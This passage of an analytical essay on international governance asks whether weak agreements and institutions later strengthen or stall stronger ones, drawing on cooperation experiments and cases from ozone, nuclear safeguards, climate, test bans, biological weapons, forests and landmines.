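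A power of refusal can also strengthen cooperation, depending on what happens after a refusal. In the experiments in Lippert and Tremewan (2021), *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, two players each had 12 units and pledged to put some of them into a common pot. Each player's payoff was

12 − own contribution + ¾ × (sum of both contributions)

In the simplest version with a veto, the pledges took effect only if both players accepted them; otherwise each player kept 12 units. If one pledged all 12 units and the other only 6, the first would receive 13.5 and the second 19.5. If the first player refused, he or she would lose 1.5 and the second would lose 7.5. Players used this threat, and adding the veto raised their joint earnings in every version of the game. In the simplest version the improvement lasted through all twenty rounds, whereas cooperation in games of this kind usually fades.

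In that game, a refusal took away what the less generous player hoped to gain, whereas in a standing body with a weak rule, it leaves that rule in force, as the reluctant member wanted. A clause that ends the agreement after some years unless members renew it would bring the agreement closer to the game, because the reluctant member would also lose something from a refusal. But the existing protection could be lost if the members failed to agree.

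### Zombie organisations

An international organisation may remain responsible for an issue long after it has stopped achieving much. To count such organisations, *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) classified seventy that promoted free trade between their members as alive, dead or "zombie" for each year from 1948 to 2013. An organisation was alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded at least as much as their size, location and other basic features would predict. It was dead if a standard yearbook of international organisations listed it as inactive or left it out. It was a zombie if it remained active but its members traded less than predicted.

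About 52% of the organisations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. These shares combine data from many years, and an organisation could move between categories. The Arab Maghreb Union, a group of North African states, became a zombie in 1994 when its leaders stopped meeting, and Gray counts it as alive again in 2013.

The figures concern one type of organisation and one measure of success. Trade can fall short because of a war that no secretariat could have prevented. An organisation may also do well at something other than trade. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, made little progress on trade but developed what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. The figures therefore don't show that 38% of all international bodies are useless, or that a zombie organisation is blocking a better one.

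Parts of Gray's evidence suggest that zombie organisations often block very little. Central Asian governments repeatedly reorganised and renamed their economic group over two decades, but its members and purpose changed little. Since they could replace the organisation whenever they liked, their reluctance to open their markets explains this better than the staying power of any institution. Gray also tested whether organisations fared worse in regions with many competing ones, and found no clear relationship. *Death of international organizations* reports that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 have ceased to exist, so governments do close bodies they no longer want.

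Gray's own explanation is staffing. Organisations were less likely to be zombies if their secretariats had real independence. They were more likely to be zombies if they were based in cities where the American government pays its diplomats extra for hardship, probably because good candidates prefer to work elsewhere. The Caribbean Community's secretariat is in Georgetown, Guyana, which was fairly prosperous when the organisation began but later became poor and violent. A 2012 review found that the secretariat struggled to fill senior posts. If Gray is right, some weak bodies stagnate because they are badly staffed, which is easier to fix than a lack of political will.

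A stagnant body can also be worth keeping. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026), a United Nations University policy brief, notes that an organisation doing the bare minimum preserves legal authority and experience at low cost, so governments can revive it when politics change. The United States created the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation in 1948 to coordinate reconstruction aid. By the late 1950s the aid had ended, and the organisation's talks on a European free trade area had failed. Its members kept meeting, and in 1961 they turned it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which took on economic statistics, country reviews and development aid.

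This example qualifies Romero and Patrick's warning about zombies, but it comes from a group of fairly similar countries that still wanted to work together. Gray recommends asking whether a body produces little because its members won't authorise more or because it lacks staff. Extra money helps only in the second case. Keeping a dormant body open has little downside only if no government uses it as an excuse to reject stricter rules. If one does, the harm includes whatever those rules would have prevented.

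### The first text as a baseline

An agreement's wording can shape later talks even if its members are free to change it, because negotiators usually start from the existing text and argue over changes to it. A proposal to cut a pollutant by 30% may seem moderate when no treaty exists, but it looks like a large new demand if countries have already agreed to freeze emissions at current levels. A government that has told its parliament the freeze was adequate must then explain why it no longer is. The form of an agreement can persist in the same way, as when the Kyoto Protocol followed the ozone agreement in setting targets and timetables.

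Nobody has run anything like an experiment on this with real treaties, but laboratory games can show whether a non-binding number affects what people do next. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, built a game around the main features of the Paris Agreement. They divided 195 German university students into groups of five and gave each student 5 black poker chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red ones worth €1 each, so a group could contribute up to 100 chips. Each chip contributed paid every member €0.05. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, a "catastrophe" cost every member €20. Each chip above 50 reduced the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, to zero at 100.

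Each red chip cost €1. Above 50 chips, another chip was worth about €0.45 to its owner, counting the €0.05 return and a two-percentage-point lower risk of losing €20. It was worth €2.25 to the five members together, so the group gained although the owner lost money. Below 50, a chip returned only €0.25 to the whole group, less than it cost. Players therefore had reason to contribute only if they trusted the others to get past 50.

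Each group first chose a target, and its members then pledged individual amounts, but neither the target nor the pledges were binding. Members made their real contributions in two stages. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). Depending on the version, they did this after the pledges, between the two stages of contributions, or at the end.

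Groups pledged more than they contributed in every version of the game. Those without grading set an average target of 84 chips, pledged 74.7 and contributed 58.1, according to Barrett's slides for a 2015 symposium at the Collège de France. Grading raised targets and pledges more reliably than contributions. Contributions increased most when players knew that grading would follow at the end. They were 19% higher than in groups without grading, which lowered the average chance of catastrophe from 84% to 62%. With so few groups, that difference could have been due to chance.

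The targets mattered indirectly, as a baseline for pledges. For each extra chip in the group's target, a member pledged about 0.2 chips more, or about one chip more across the group. Members who saw higher pledges expected more from the others, and those who expected more gave more. The target had no other clear effect. A low first target could therefore lead to modest pledges, low expectations and small contributions. But the groups chose their own targets, so more cooperative groups may simply have set higher ones.

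Free riders did the most damage. Six of the 39 groups contributed 50 chips or fewer, which made catastrophe certain. On average, these groups had 1.66 members who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, compared with 0.09 in the eleven most successful groups. When other members saw this, they cut their own contributions in the second stage. Bad grades carried no financial penalty, and Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that relying on review alone to change free riders' behaviour would be imprudent.

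Barrett and Dannenberg found no evidence that review harmed cooperation, and recommended adding other measures to it rather than replacing it. This result mildly favors weak institutions, but the game only compared pledges with a review to pledges without one. Players had no stronger agreement to choose, so the game could not have detected a weak agreement crowding out a stronger one. They also mention earlier experiments in which other kinds of non-binding institution did undermine cooperation, by giving players another source of frustration.

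Later work supports the finding that review changes pledges more easily than contributions. *Making and breaking promises* (Koch and Lange, 2026) added uncertainty about how much a contribution would cost. Without review, players pledged cautiously, and the uncertainty could also affect their later contributions. Review raised the pledges. Lippert and Tremewan's game produced better results, but its review included a veto that could cancel the deal. The Paris Agreement's review has no such veto, so it more closely resembles Barrett and Dannenberg's grades.

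In another experiment, some groups negotiated a uniform commitment binding every participant to the same contribution, while others negotiated individual commitments, as in the Paris Agreement. Individual commitments attracted as many participants but produced much lower contributions. *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* (Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt, 2022) repeated the comparison in simulated climate talks among people who practise diplomacy as a hobby, and its results also favoured the uniform commitment. If that holds for governments, the Paris Agreement's looser form reduced ambition somewhat, though an American president who could not get a uniform commitment through the Senate did not have the choice that the players had.

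Simulated diplomats don't answer to a parliament, an oil industry or an electorate, and their talks end after a short time. Real negotiators can wait years for a rival government to lose office, and they know that a concession today will be the starting point for the next demand. A more direct test of whether a weak agreement prevents a stronger one would have some groups adopt a weak agreement early and others adopt none, then offer both the same strong agreement several rounds later. The results would still depend on how the experimenters represented firms that had invested in the weak rule and officials who had staked their reputations on it.

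## Which weak agreements were later strengthened?

Real treaties involve the companies, parliaments and elections that laboratory games leave out, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the weak agreement. The ozone treaties come closest to what optimists hope for. Governments began in 1985 with an agreement that required no cuts, and five years later they agreed to stop making the main ozone-depleting chemicals.

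### Ozone

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Chemists warned in 1974 that these chemicals could destroy the ozone that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to cooperate on research and share information, but it didn't limit any chemical. Every country has since ratified it, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP, 2018).

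Two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1987 negotiators added the Montreal Protocol. Its original text, reproduced in the European Union's legal database EUR-Lex, required members to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by the late 1990s. Poorer countries had ten years longer. The cut would go ahead unless a two-thirds majority voted to stop it, so a deadlock would have left the stricter rule in force.

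Halving CFC production soon looked inadequate. By 1988 researchers had linked the ozone hole to CFCs, and DuPont, the largest producer, had announced that it would stop making them. In London in June 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000. In Copenhagen two years later, they moved the deadline for rich countries to 1996.

They could move this fast partly because the protocol has a quick way to tighten limits, called an adjustment, as well as the usual slow one, an amendment.

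| | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What it can change | Limits on chemicals the protocol already covers | The list of chemicals and other rules |
| Whom it binds | Every member | Only members that ratify it |
| When it takes effect | Usually six months after official notice | After enough members ratify it |
| Example | London, 1990: about eight months | Kigali, 2016: more than two years |

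Members of the Montreal Protocol must first try to reach consensus on an adjustment. If they fail, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote, according to the treaty text published by Japan's economy ministry, METI. The new limit then binds every member, including those that voted against it, under a clause quoted in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. In practice, members have adopted adjustments by consensus, but the possibility of a vote gives a government that expects to lose a reason to settle.

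At first, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption, which gave the United States and Western Europe a great deal of control. An amendment published by UNEP replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest, so that neither group could impose an adjustment on the other.

A member that dislikes an adjustment can still withdraw from the protocol, but it would lose trade by leaving. Members agreed to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the protocol, then to stop selling to them, and to restrict trade in products containing CFCs. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how outsiders had fewer places to sell as more countries joined, until staying out became very hard to justify.

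Trade sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, so outsiders may not believe the threat. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* argues that outsiders believed the Montreal Protocol's threat because members feared that CFC production would otherwise move abroad. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other members implicitly threatened to restrict its trade, and Russia backed down. Members never had to carry out a further threat to restrict trade in goods made with CFCs but not containing them.

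Copying these measures may be difficult. Barrett thought they probably broke trade law's rule against discriminating between countries, although no government had complained about them by 1999. Cihon and colleagues add that fear of conflict with WTO rules has led drafters of environmental treaties to avoid trade measures.

The London meeting also created a fund through which rich countries pay for poorer ones to switch to other chemicals. India had planned to produce more CFCs and at first refused to join, but it joined in 1992, after the fund was in place. Barrett argues that the payments made it fairer to threaten countries that had little interest in protecting the ozone layer. The payments also created the new problem of getting rich countries to keep paying.

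Economists disagree about how much of the first cuts the protocol caused. Barrett's coalition model suggests that it caused little of them, and the United States had good reason to act alone. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol's cuts would cost the country about $21 billion but prevent more than $1 trillion of damage to Americans, even if no other country acted.

Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested whether countries had behaved as if no treaty existed. Their theory predicted that if each country weighed only its own costs and benefits, taking the others' behaviour as given, cuts would rise almost linearly with national income. The cuts of the late 1980s fitted this pattern. Downs and colleagues' observation that most cuts came before ratification also suggests that countries behaved as if no treaty existed.

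The test depended on doubtful data. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that many of the emissions figures were estimates that overstated the cuts, and that the estimation method seemed to have created the link with income. The predicted pattern disappeared when the test used the figures that countries had reported to UNEP. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that they had used the data available at the time, which was all that governments could have responded to. This is a reasonable defence of the test as a study of what governments intended, but it doesn't show how far emissions fell.

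Even if the doubters are right about the 1980s, the protocol may have mattered much more later. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, used data from about thirty countries between 1976 and 1988 to estimate how CFC production changed as incomes rose. Production rose with income until about $16,000 a head in 1986 dollars, far above the level in most developing countries. By extending this pattern, they calculated that production would have tripled over fifty years without the protocol. That is probably too high, because cheap substitutes would have replaced some CFCs anyway. But given this pattern, both sides could be partly right, since rich countries might have cut CFCs by themselves while poorer ones needed the fund and the trade measures.

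Barrett came to regard the Montreal Protocol as a success. In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2010), he notes that it did more to limit climate change than the Kyoto Protocol attempted, because CFCs also trap heat.

The Kigali Amendment extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the climate-warming substitutes for CFCs, and gave developing countries later deadlines. The conference paper *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* compared the emissions of participating states with a weighted average of non-participants, and found that Kigali sharply reduced participants' HFC emissions. The comparison adjusts for the kinds of states that tend to join, but some bias may remain because the European Union had begun limiting HFCs in 2015, before the amendment existed. The United States Senate approved Kigali by 69 votes to 27 in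 2022. Many American firms wanted the amendment because they already made the next generation of refrigerants.

The ozone rules became stricter mainly because the science grew more alarming and replacements became cheaper. The adjustment procedure let governments respond quickly to both, and the trade measures and the fund brought in countries that would have lagged behind. The Vienna Convention probably contributed less. It gave negotiators a forum and a text to build on, but the United States had restricted CFCs in spray cans in 1978 without a treaty, and might have called a conference after the ozone hole appeared even if the convention had not existed.

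### Nuclear safeguards

Most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections, known as safeguards, to check that they keep this promise. From the early 1970s, a country that joined the treaty without nuclear weapons had to declare all its nuclear material. Inspectors compared the country's records with what they found at declared sites to check that nobody had diverted uranium or plutonium to a bomb.

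This system had an obvious gap, because a government could build a plant without declaring it. Countries with large civilian nuclear industries, especially West Germany and Japan, had pressed for narrow inspections to protect commercial secrets. The IAEA had the right to request special inspections elsewhere, but had not used it to look for undeclared plants.

Iraq exploited the gap during the 1980s. Inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, some of them in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors didn't enter. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors access to any site. They found a large secret programme within months, although Iraqi soldiers once fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying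 away the equipment.

The discovery depended on the war. Ordinary safeguards had falsely reassured other governments, and might have kept doing so for years if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait. The break-even calculation counts this harm only if *a*, the share of harm a weak agreement removes, allows for mistaken confidence as well as for the violations that inspectors prevent.

The IAEA's governing board reaffirmed the agency's right to special inspections in 1992. The agency soon tried to use that right in North Korea, where laboratory analysis of samples suggested that the government had understated its plutonium. In 1993, North Korea refused access to two suspected waste sites and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A clear legal right was therefore not enough to secure access for inspectors.

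The agency then worked on a broader reform, introducing some measures under its existing authority, such as swabbing declared sites for traces of nuclear material. The rest needed new consent from governments, so in May 1997 the board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, on research that uses no nuclear material, and on the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples to look for undeclared work.

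Each state decides for itself whether to accept the protocol. By the end of 2024 it was in force in more than 140 states, but not in Argentina, Brazil, Egypt or Saudi Arabia, among others. Iran signed it in 2003 and has applied it for two periods without ratifying it, most recently until February 2021. The protocol is therefore not in force in some of the states where inspectors would most like wider access. An adjustment like those made under the ozone treaty would have bound these states too, though several might have refused to join a treaty that allowed one.

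The shock of discovering what inspectors had missed in Iraq led governments to strengthen the IAEA's safeguards. The existing system, though weak, made this easier. The IAEA already had trained inspectors, agreements with most governments and a board that could approve a new text, so nobody had to found an organisation first. The United States also pushed for the reform and had shared intelligence on where to look in Iraq.

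### From Kyoto to Paris

The climate agreements are a less clear case of a weak arrangement becoming strong. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits for industrialised countries, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012, but none for China or India. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, called the protocol "really just a beginning" and warned that it might not achieve the cuts it promised. A year later, Barrett criticised the negotiators for concentrating on targets instead of first asking what kind of agreement they could enforce.

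The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and Canada withdrew when it was set to miss its target. The countries that stayed met their combined target, but the collapse of Eastern European industry in the 1990s accounted for much of the reduction in emissions. In 2012 governments meeting in Doha amended the protocol to add a second round of limits for the years to 2020. Japan and Russia refused new targets, and the amendment came into force only on 31 December 2020, the day the round ended.

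By then governments had switched to pledge and review. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each member must submit a new climate pledge every five years, and each pledge is meant to go further than the last, but members have no legal duty to meet their targets. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* credits this design with attracting more than 190 members, but notes that it also lets them pledge too little or fail to do what they pledged.

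Climate targets became more ambitious even as the obligations weakened. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* finds that average targets under Paris were well above those of Kyoto or Doha, perhaps because governments promise more when they see others taking part. At least for stated targets, this fits Gilligan's argument that broad membership need not reduce ambition. But governments may raise their promises more readily than their effort, as players did in Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory game.

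UNEP's annual "emissions gap" report compares countries' plans with the Paris Agreement's goals of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Projected warming this century has fallen since 2015, though not steadily.

| UNEP report | Warming if countries meet their pledges | Warming under current policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3–3.5°C | n/a |
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
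| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

Projected warming based on governments' pledges is 0.4 to 0.9°C lower than when they adopted the Paris Agreement. The starting figure appears in Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, the 2024 and 2025 figures in the University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, and the latest in Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

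UNEP says the Paris Agreement played a key role in lowering warming projections and encouraging renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions growth has also slowed, from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% since 2016. But China's construction boom had begun to fade before Paris, which accounts for part of the slowdown.

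Some of the fall in projected warming comes from changes in the calculation. According to the University of Oxford's summary, new methods account for 0.1°C of the roughly 0.3°C improvement in 2025, and the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement was expected to cancel another 0.1°C, so the new pledges had barely changed the outlook. Climate Action Tracker, a separate research project, reported through the NewClimate Institute that its outlook had hardly changed in four years.

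Cheap technology is another explanation. Solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts, according to UNEP's summary of the 2026 report (reprinted in Desdemona Despair, *UN Emissions Gap Report*, 2026). German subsidies and Chinese factories were already pushing solar panel prices down quickly before the Paris Agreement. The countries on course to meet their pledges often chose easy ones, which have no depth in Downs and colleagues' sense. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist, notes that these countries' targets are typically much weaker than what current trends would deliver anyway.

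The conference paper that found a large effect for Kigali found no detectable effect of Kyoto or Paris on members' emissions. It attributes the difference to the ozone protocol letting members cut off trade with only the offending country, which the climate agreements don't provide for.

That comparison could still miss part of Paris's effect. If the agreement persuaded investors to build more solar factories, panels became cheaper for members and outsiders alike. Paris therefore probably contributed to the lower projections, but nobody has shown how much. The new pledges, if fully implemented, would cut emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035. UNEP's pathway for staying below 2°C requires a 24% cut, and its pathway for returning to 1.5°C by 2100 requires 45%.

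Membership in the Paris Agreement widened because governments could set their own targets, and because the United States and China, the two largest emitters, announced theirs together in 2014. The climate outlook improved largely because clean energy became cheap. The United States has left the agreement twice, most recently in January 2026.

### Comparing the causes

| | Ozone | Nuclear safeguards | Climate |
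|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap substitutes | Replacements for CFCs | None | Solar and wind power |
| Shock | Antarctic ozone hole | Iraq's secret programme | None as sudden |
| Built-in procedure | Adjustments bind all members | The board can approve new rules, but states must accept them | New pledges every five years, set by each state |
| Leading state | United States | United States | United States and China, until the United States left |

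Cheap substitutes helped most where cost was the main obstacle to stricter rules. Chemical firms that sold the substitutes came to support such rules, but an oil producer still loses from stricter rules however cheap solar panels become. Nuclear safeguards had no comparable substitute, but wider inspections were a fairly small burden for a government with nothing to hide.

Both shocks exposed a specific failure that officials could fix. The ozone hole was linked to a few chemicals made by a few companies, and the Iraq case involved places that inspectors had not been allowed to see. Floods and heatwaves have not had the same effect on climate policy, partly because no single rule would prevent them.

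The built-in procedures differed in how well they could turn this pressure into stronger obligations. Under the ozone procedure, a decision by most members bound all of them within months. The IAEA's board could write a stronger agreement, but each government had to accept it, and some were still waiting or refusing almost three decades later. The Paris procedure requires governments to make new pledges every five years, but a government can satisfy it with an easy pledge.

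The United States pressed for strict ozone rules partly because its own companies expected limits at home and wanted European competitors to face the same limits. That interest lasted through several changes of president. American support for the Paris Agreement depended much more on who was in office. Because each country sets its own target, the agreement could not hold a new administration to the previous one's promise.

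## Which weak agreements stayed weak or stood in the way?

Within five years, members of the ozone treaties went from a text with no limits to a deadline for ending CFC production. The nuclear powers banned some nuclear tests in 1963 but took another 33 years to agree on a treaty banning all of them, which is still not in force. Whether the weak agreement caused a delay like this depends on what the important governments would have signed at the time without it.

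### Nuclear tests

By the late 1950s, scientists were finding radioactive strontium from bomb tests in milk and in children's teeth, and protest movements had formed in several countries. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, and more tests took place in 1962 than in any other year.

The three governments had been discussing a complete ban but disagreed about inspections. Instruments of the time could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. In July 1963 negotiators dropped underground tests from the talks and finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks.

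The three countries tested more after the treaty than before it, according to the yearly counts of the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group.

| Country | Tests to the end of 1962 | Tests from 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 300 | 730 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 494 |
| Britain | 23 | 22 |

All the tests in the right-hand column took place underground, so the treaty did far more to reduce fallout than to slow the arms race. A United Nations scientific committee estimates that the average person's yearly radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts, about a twentieth of the natural background, and later fell by more than 95%. France and China stayed outside the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, but their explosions made up only about 7% of the total force of all atmospheric tests. Some of the decline in fallout might have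 happened anyway, because the superpowers had just finished very large test series. But their earlier pause, without a treaty, had lasted less than three years.

Critics of the treaty say that it reduced public pressure for a full ban. The historian Paul Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), reports that 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, and only 16% did in 1964. Boyer lists the treaty among several causes. The Cuban missile crisis had also passed without a war, and Vietnam soon took up activists' attention. The treaty probably did contribute, because many people had joined the protests out of fear for their children's health, and it removed that danger while leaving the weapons programmes alone.

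The treaty also strengthened the programmes. In return for their support, President Kennedy promised American military chiefs an active underground testing programme and well-funded weapons laboratories. Fifteen years later, when President Carter was negotiating a complete ban, the directors of the two main laboratories went to the White House to argue against it.

However, a complete ban may not have been achievable in 1963. Negotiators would have had to close the gap between three inspections and seven, and then two-thirds of the Senate would have had to accept a ban that many senators thought the Soviet Union could evade. The chance of both happening was probably low, though no one can put a number on it. The partial treaty was clearly worth having for its effect on fallout, since it removed most of that harm. But it removed almost none of the harm from the arms race, so on that count,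 by the break-even calculation, even a small loss in the chance of a full ban would have outweighed the treaty's benefit.

Later steps were slow. In the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty did not take effect until 1990, although both sides said they would respect the limit from 1976. In the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of breaking it. Many seismologists disagreed, because the rock under the main Soviet site carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada and made explosions look bigger than they were. In 1988 each side let the other measure a test at its own site. Settling this dispute over a weak limit gave both sides practice in verification.

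Governments finally negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty after the Cold War. India blocked it in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that decides by consensus, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, so any one of them can block it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In 2025 the treaty still lacked ratifications from nine of the 44, including the United States, China, Russia and India.

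The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025. The treaty's preparatory organisation runs some 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six North Korean tests. An agreement can change what governments do before it takes legal effect, although simulations and old test data had also made testing less necessary for the largest powers.

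### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, make or stockpile any germs or toxins as weapons, but it set up no inspectors. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself.

The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three sponsors, expanded its secret weapons programme soon after signing. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe the programme in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). It employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine maker. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and other governments had no way to check. President Boris Yeltsin admitted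 the truth in 1992.

The missing inspections explain only part of this, because no convention with real inspections was available. Britain's first draft would have let the UN investigate alleged attacks, but the Soviet government refused intrusive inspection in arms treaties of that period. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and did not insist on checks. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the convention had almost no depth for either superpower, since the United States had already stopped its program and the Soviet Union did not intend to stop its own.

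The Biological Weapons Convention may have done some harm by giving Western governments false confidence, as nuclear safeguards did about Iraq. It also did some good, because it made the Soviet programme a treaty violation, which Britain and the United States could raise with Moscow once defectors had revealed it. And governments remained willing to negotiate stricter treaties on related weapons. Negotiators had separated biological from chemical weapons because a biological ban looked easier to agree, and the convention obliged its members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a permanent inspectorate, opened for signature in 1993.

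From 1995, governments tried to add checks to the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft protocol would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspicious sites. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that his government would not accept the draft or any revision of it. The United States objected that inspectors would be unlikely to catch a determined cheat, because the same equipment can make both vaccines and weapons, and that visits would expose secrets held by drug companies and by American defence laboratories. Several other governments had doubts about the text, but the American refusal ended the talks.

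The first part, that weak inspections are worse than none, is an argument against partial agreements in general. It may have been correct about the draft. But refusing a weak agreement helps bring about a strong one only if somebody is working on the strong one, and the Bush administration was not. That December it tried to end the negotiating group's mandate. The convention has had no inspections in the 25 years since. Its members set up a support office in 2006 with three staff, whereas the chemical inspectorate employs several hundred people.

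Members reopened the subject in 2022 by creating a working group on seven topics, one of them compliance and verification. After its August 2026 session, the group had five negotiating days left, in December, to finish its recommendations for a review conference in 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates had moved closer to agreement on a body to review new science, including how often it would report. They remained deeply divided over controls on the transfer of biological materials and equipment, which some states see as a safeguard and others as a barrier to peaceful research. A science body would be useful, but the convention would still have no inspections.

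### Forests

The two test bans and the biological convention at least prohibited something. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov argues that governments sometimes create institutions so that nothing will happen. His main example is the United Nations Forum on Forests.

Rich countries wanted a forest treaty at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit. Malaysia, India, Brazil and others refused, seeing it as an attempt to control their land, and the summit produced only a statement of principles with "non-legally binding" in its title. Two temporary UN panels then discussed forests for five years. By 2000 the United States had also turned against a treaty, so governments instead founded the UN Forum on Forests, which every UN member may attend. The forum cannot make binding policy, has no large fund and relies on countries to voluntarily report their own progress.

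Dimitrov attended many of these talks and interviewed delegates. In *Hostage to Norms* (2005), he attributes the outcome to the expectation that responsible governments deal with environmental problems together. Most governments did not want a forest policy, but they did not want to be seen abandoning the talks. A permanent forum satisfied the expectation while requiring little of them.

Dimitrov's *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (2020) turns this into a general concept, defining an empty institution as one whose members have deliberately left it unable to make or carry out policy. He thinks such bodies can hide the failure of a negotiation from the public and head off demands for real rules by making it look as if the issue is already being handled. They differ from institutions that try and fail, and from Gray's zombies, which may have started with real tasks and then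 lost their staff or their purpose.

It is hard to tell early on whether an institution will stay weak. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, and a sceptic in 1985 could easily have dismissed it as a substitute for action. But even then, the convention set out how members could add protocols with limits, and a group of governments was already pressing for one. Members of the UN Forum on Forests repeatedly discussed a binding treaty and put it off. They adopted another non-binding text in 2007, and in 2015 they extended the forum to 2030 with much the same powers.

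Dimitrov's other examples are less convincing. They include the Copenhagen Accord, the short political text that leaders produced when the 2009 climate summit broke down. The accord did cover up a failure, but it gained substance when countries attached their own emissions pledges to it, a method the Paris Agreement later used.

The forum mostly reflected governments' existing reluctance to sign a forest treaty, since they had failed to agree on one eight years before creating it. Its effect since then, good or bad, is hard to find. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that the world cleared 17.6 million hectares of forest a year in the 1990s and 10.9 million a year in the decade to 2025. Much of the best-documented progress came from national policy, such as Brazil's use of satellites and police against illegal clearing in the Amazon after 2004. Campaigners also acted without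 governments, founding the Forest Stewardship Council in 1993 to certify timber. The empty forum evidently did not stop this work, though certifying timber does little about land cleared for cattle and soya.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

Governments have sometimes left a consensus forum when they wanted more than all its members would agree to. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, is a general treaty whose members add protocols on particular weapons by consensus.

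In May 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) tightened their protocol on landmines. The new rules required many mines to be detectable or to switch themselves off, with long transition periods, but did not ban them. The campaign against mines continued. Five months later Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments back within 14 months to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. They negotiated it outside the CCW under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, failed to get it and stayed out. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the ban, and its members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

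Negotiations over cluster munitions followed a similar course. These weapons scatter small bomblets over a wide area, and many fail to explode and later kill civilians. After Israel used large numbers of them in Lebanon in 2006, the CCW's members could not agree to negotiate a ban. Norway started separate talks a few months later, and governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did not join.

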